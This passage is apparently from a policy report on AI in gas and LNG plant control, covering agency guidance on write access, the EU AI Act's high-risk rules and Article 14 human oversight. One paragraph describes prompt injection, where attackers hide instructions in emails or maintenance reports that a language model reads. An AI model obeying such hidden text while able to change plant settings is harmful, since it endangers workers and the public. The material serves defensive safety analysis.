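Predictive models usually work at levels 0 to 3, while language models usually work at levels 4 and 5 on data exported from the plant. This pattern is not a rule. An AI that coordinates two valves on a distillation column, as at ENEOS Materials, doesn't clearly fit it. Honeywell's Experion Cognition also departs from it by bringing a small language model into the control room, although the model mainly turns written procedures into instructions that experts verify.

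The agencies' firmest statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because these models can produce false but plausible information. The agencies offer no test results to support this.

They define "safety" as functional safety, so the sentence most clearly rules out a language model that decides whether to trip a plant. It probably also covers Alhazmi's model, which left the interlocks alone but decided when to switch on protective controls and cut production, because those decisions determined whether the reactor reached its pressure limit. A language model that drafts a rule for engineers to check is different because the engineers make the safety decision.

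### Why write access matters

Suppose the AI that advises on a separator runs on a server outside the control network. The plant sends the AI readings, and the AI displays its advice on a separate screen. An attacker who takes over the server can steal the readings and mislead the operator, but cannot move a valve. If the AI is allowed to write to the control system, the attacker can write to it too.

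How much power depends on what the AI may write. Take the 20-cubic-metre separator from the drifting-sensor example, with 60 cubic metres of liquid flowing in each hour. If the AI can only choose a level setpoint between 40 and 60 percent, and a separate controller enforces that range, the attacker cannot push the level to its 70 percent alarm by changing the setpoint. If the AI controls the outlet valve directly, the attacker can close it, and the level will rise from 50 percent to the 85 percent trip in

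(0.85 − 0.50) × 20 / 60 ≈ 0.12 hours

or seven minutes. The trip should then protect the vessel, provided that the attacker cannot reach that as well.

CISA and its partners therefore prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no permanent connection back in. This suits advisory AI, but a closed-loop AI has to send commands back. The safest place for a closed-loop AI is inside the control network, although software updates and the vendor's remote support then become possible ways in for attackers.

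Language models add another risk, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. A model with access to emails and maintenance reports might have connected the clues at Freeport, but anyone who could email it could also have tried to manipulate it. Preferably, a model that can read widely should not also be able to change the plant's settings.

The Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021 shows how doubt about the boundary between office and plant networks can lead an operator to shut down. Colonial carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel to the US East Coast. Criminals got into its office network through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, as chief executive Joseph Blount told the US Senate, and installed ransomware. Colonial had no evidence that they had reached the control system, but it shut the pipeline down to keep them out and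 began restarting it only five days later. PHMSA later proposed a penalty of almost $1 million, mainly over control-room management, and said Colonial's poor planning for a manual restart had added to the disruption.

AI played no part in the attack. But each link between an AI server and the control system adds a connection that a company must be able to rule out as compromised, or cut, before it can safely keep running. If a plant can't operate without its AI, cutting the link would also stop the plant.

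In May 2025, CISA warned that unsophisticated attackers were targeting the control systems of US oil and gas companies with basic methods, and that poor security could let them disrupt operations or even cause physical damage. In the joint guidance, the agencies expect AI-enabled attacks on industrial systems to increase as companies install more AI.

### Which gas companies the EU AI Act covers

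The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. Most of the duties relevant to a gas plant apply only to "high-risk" AI. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as some pressure equipment, or because the Act lists its use. The list includes safety components used in managing and operating the gas supply. *Recital 55*, in the Act's preamble, explains that they are listed because their failure could endanger people on a large scale and disrupt ordinary life.

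LNG terminals fall within the gas supply category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes LNG system operators in that category, along with companies that produce, treat, store or transport natural gas. EU energy law uses "LNG system operator" both for companies that liquefy gas and for those that import LNG and turn it back into gas.

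The Act's high-risk category covers gas but not oil, and the Commission's draft explicitly excludes oil pipelines, refineries and storage. A European company could therefore use AI to interpret leak alarms on an oil pipeline like Enbridge's Line 6B without the system counting as high-risk. The Marshall spill from that line showed that oil leaks can also do serious harm, so the danger hardly justifies treating oil and gas differently.

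The Commission narrows the category further by counting the AI only if an EU member state has identified the company using it as a "critical entity" under a separate directive on essential services. Two identical terminals could therefore have different duties. A vendor may not know which of its customers are on the list, because customers do not have to tell the vendor. The Commission suggests that customers on the list ask for compliance in their contracts. The Commission's reading is open to challenge, since the directive defines critical infrastructure as whatever is necessary for an essential service, without mentioning a company's official status.

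Under the scope provisions in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), vendors who sell AI in the EU must comply with the Act wherever they are based. But a plant in Louisiana does not come under the Act merely because it ships LNG to Europe.

### What counts as a safety component

Legislators clarified the definition of a safety component in 2026 because they thought the old one might make too many systems high-risk (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Under the new wording, an AI is a safety component if the intended purpose set by its vendor is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

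AI that a company uses solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Whether a closed-loop AI counts as high-risk will often depend on the effect of a failure. An AI that saves steam has no safety purpose, but it could still overfill a column. Whether that would endanger anybody depends on the other safeguards. In its draft, the Commission says companies should take into account any backup system that directly protects the plant and could prevent the harm. A separate trip could therefore keep an AI out of the high-risk category, much as it can reduce the assessment that Japan's guidelines require.

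The Commission states explicitly that human involvement does not change an AI's purpose, so a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring an operator to approve each action. The Act exempts narrow or preparatory tasks, but the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to be of little use here, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than such tasks (*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, 2026). Splitting the work between several AI agents does not avoid the category either if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

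The boundary is unclear for advisory tools. Under the European Commission's draft, an AI is a safety component if it detects situations that may directly lead to physical harm, or maintenance needs that would directly put the plant at risk if unmet. The only gas example on the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page is a tool that predicts when a pipeline needs maintenance. It is not high-risk, because it does not control safety functions and the existing safety systems work independently of it.

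The electricity examples on the same page are hard to reconcile. An AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns is high-risk, but one that warns the control centre of an impending incident is not, because it is one precaution among several and only gives operators more options. A gas company could find support for classifying a leak-warning tool either way.

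### The duties for high-risk AI

The vendor, or "provider", has to meet Articles 9 to 15 before selling the system. The operating company is usually the "deployer" and has its own duties under Article 26. A company that builds its own AI, as PETRONAS did, would have both sets. For AI that cuts the feed when a separator's pressure rises, the main duties would look roughly like this:

| Article | What it requires | Example for the separator |
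|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them, and test against criteria set in advance | Test blocked outlets and frozen sensors |
| 10 | Use relevant, representative data with as few errors as possible | Include summer, winter and rare upsets |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date | Record how each model version was trained |
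| 12 | Make the system log events automatically | Record readings and commands |
| 13 | Give users clear instructions, including accuracy and known limits | State which pressures and flows the AI has learned from |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Show what the AI is doing and provide a way to stop it |
| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cyber-security | Resist bad readings and tampered training data |
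| 26 | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs | Train operators and suspend the AI if it becomes dangerous |

Most of this would be familiar to an engineer who knows IEC 61511. However, the Act sets no numerical failure rate and lets the provider decide what accuracy is appropriate and what remaining risk is acceptable. For gas supply, the provider also checks its own compliance and doesn't need an outside assessor. The technical standards that will support the Act therefore matter more than its general wording.

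The minimum period for keeping logs is too short for some accidents. Article 26 requires the company to keep them for an appropriate period of at least six months. At Freeport, the relief valve repeatedly released LNG between 21 October and 26 December 2021. If the plant had used an AI and deleted its logs after six months, the logs for almost three-quarters of that period would have been gone when the pipe burst the following June. Regulators can cite the word "appropriate" to require the company to keep logs for longer, and storage is cheap.

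### What Article 14 means by human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
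- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

None of these requires a person to approve each action in advance. The power to "reverse" an output implies that the output may already have taken effect.

The rest of Article 14 supports this reading. For most AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The legislators could have required prior approval for gas supply too, but they did not, and they left Article 14 unchanged when they amended the Act in 2026.

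Human approval may still be the right oversight for some actions, such as restarting a pipeline after an unexplained loss of pressure, because oversight measures have to match the risk, the context and the AI's autonomy.

For high-risk AI, Article 14 allows supervised autonomy but not full autonomy. Article 26 requires a company using such AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not require them to work in a particular place or watch constantly, so it is less strict about attendance than the US rules for LNG plants. One team in a distant control room could oversee several European terminals, if other laws allowed it.

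A closed-loop AI can be stopped safely only if something else takes over the equipment it controls, such as a valve it is holding half open. That could be a conventional controller, a procedure that brings the unit to a safe condition, or an operator who still knows how to run it. Reversing the AI's output may also come too late, because warming a heat exchanger again does not repair a crack. Actions that could cause damage that can't be undone therefore need limits set beforehand.

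Giving operators the authority to switch an AI off can be as hard as giving them a button to do it. The operators at ENEOS Materials could switch the AI off, but several times they phoned a colleague to ask whether they were allowed to. Under Article 26, a European company would have to ensure that its operators had that authority in practice, which probably means telling them that nobody will blame them for an unnecessary stop.

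### When the rules take effect

The high-risk duties were due to apply to gas supply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, so they will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

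The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards that companies can follow to be presumed compliant with the EU AI Act. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Standards for the other requirements, such as human oversight and robustness, were still in preparation.

The guidelines on what counts as high-risk are unfinished too. The European Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026, before the new definition of a safety component became law. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It appears not to have published one by early December. The final guidelines will only interpret the Act, and courts could disagree with them.

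AI already in service before 2 December 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Legal 500 adds that the exemption applies to a type and model, so a vendor may be able to keep selling an unchanged product after the deadline.

This exemption spares companies from rebuilding working systems, but could discourage them from improving their AI. Models become less accurate as a plant changes, and it is unclear when retraining counts as a significant change in design. The final guidelines or a regulator should settle this before companies start leaving old models unchanged to avoid the Act.

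### The rules applied to two systems

The joint guidance is straightforward to apply to STELLAR, the PETRONAS tool that recommends settings while an LNG plant cools down. STELLAR only gives advice, so it can work from exported data, and operators make every change themselves. A formal change procedure for each recommendation would be far too slow during a start-up, so the plant would have to approve the tool and its limits beforehand. The agencies would also want to know how often the tool's advice is wrong, which PETRONAS has not published.

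Suppose a European liquefaction plant owned by a critical entity used STELLAR after December 2027. If the vendor sold the tool as a way to start up faster, it would look like performance optimisation. Advice to cool too quickly could crack the heat exchanger and release flammable gas, but if separate controls reliably limited the cooling rate, the tool would probably not be high-risk. If the vendor instead sold the same software, with the same danger, as protection against cracking, its purpose would be to prevent damage, and it would probably be high-risk.

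The closed-loop AI at ENEOS Materials fits the guidance less easily because it moves valves without a person approving each change. But the companies did much of what the agencies later recommended. They tested the AI on a simulator, had operators enter its advice by hand for six months, set fixed limits on it and left the interlocks in place. It also acts slowly enough for people to intervene. Its weakest point is the fallback to manual control, which is acceptable under the guidance but depends on operators staying in practice. The companies have not described how they protect the AI from attackers.

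The butadiene column would fall outside the gas category because it belongs to a chemical plant, but the same controller could fall within that category in a European gas-treatment plant. The controller's purpose is to save steam and hold a level, not to prevent accidents, so its classification would depend on what happens when it fails. If an independent trip could stop the column from overfilling, the owner would have a good argument that the AI was not high-risk.

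An AI that moves valves could therefore be exempt from most of the Act, while one that only warns of dangerous leaks might have to comply in full. This is partly reasonable, because an automatic trip protects people better than a hesitant supervisor does. But regulators should grant an exemption because of a trip only if the company has also looked for harm that the trip cannot prevent, such as equipment wear.

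### Are the rules too cautious?

One could argue that the agencies are too wary of AI that controls equipment. Conventional controllers move valves without approval, and the ENEOS Materials AI has also done this for more than four years. A general preference for a human in the loop could slow plants' responses and lead operators to approve whatever appears on the screen. The warning about language models also came before Alhazmi's main model kept a simulated reactor within its limits in all 39 trials.

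Those trials don't refute the warning, because the plant was simulated, an ordinary table of rules did equally well, and 39 successes cannot establish the reliability of a safety function. The agencies also leave room for AI like the one at ENEOS Materials, since they ask companies to limit active control rather than avoid it. They could improve their advice by distinguishing an AI that can only make small setpoint changes within fixed limits from one that can open any valve.

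The AI Act's caution creates a different problem, because the heaviest burden falls on AI built to improve safety. To avoid the paperwork, a vendor might drop a leak-warning tool or describe it as an efficiency product. The clause about dangerous failures makes relabelling harder but does not remove the incentive. However, a company that relies on a leak warning ought to test it, record what it does and train people to use it anyway. Compliance should add little cost for a company that already does this well, though smaller vendors may struggle without finished standards.

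### Is the oversight real?

The opposite criticism is that both documents rely on people to catch the AI's mistakes, which people do badly. Article 14 requires providers to enable oversight, but it sets no minimum for how many mistakes a supervisor has to catch. Operators who know that they may trust the AI too much may still do so. An operator could have a clear screen, a training certificate and a stop button, and still miss a plausible mistake during a night shift. The company might then use that person's presence to defend a system that nobody was effectively controlling.

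The EU AI Act and the 2025 joint guidance each partly address the risk that an operator fails to notice a problem. Besides human oversight, the Act requires the provider to reduce risks through design and make the AI robust, so the provider cannot rely on a supervisor to make up for a bad model. The agencies recommend fail-safes and independent checks alongside human judgement.

Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the AI effectively. A regulator could require the provider to test this in a simulator with deliberately wrong outputs, measuring how often trained operators notice the errors and how quickly they regain control. The unfinished European standards would be a good place to specify such a test. If operators missed too many errors, the provider would have to tighten the AI's limits or give the job to an interlock, rather than add another warning to the manual.
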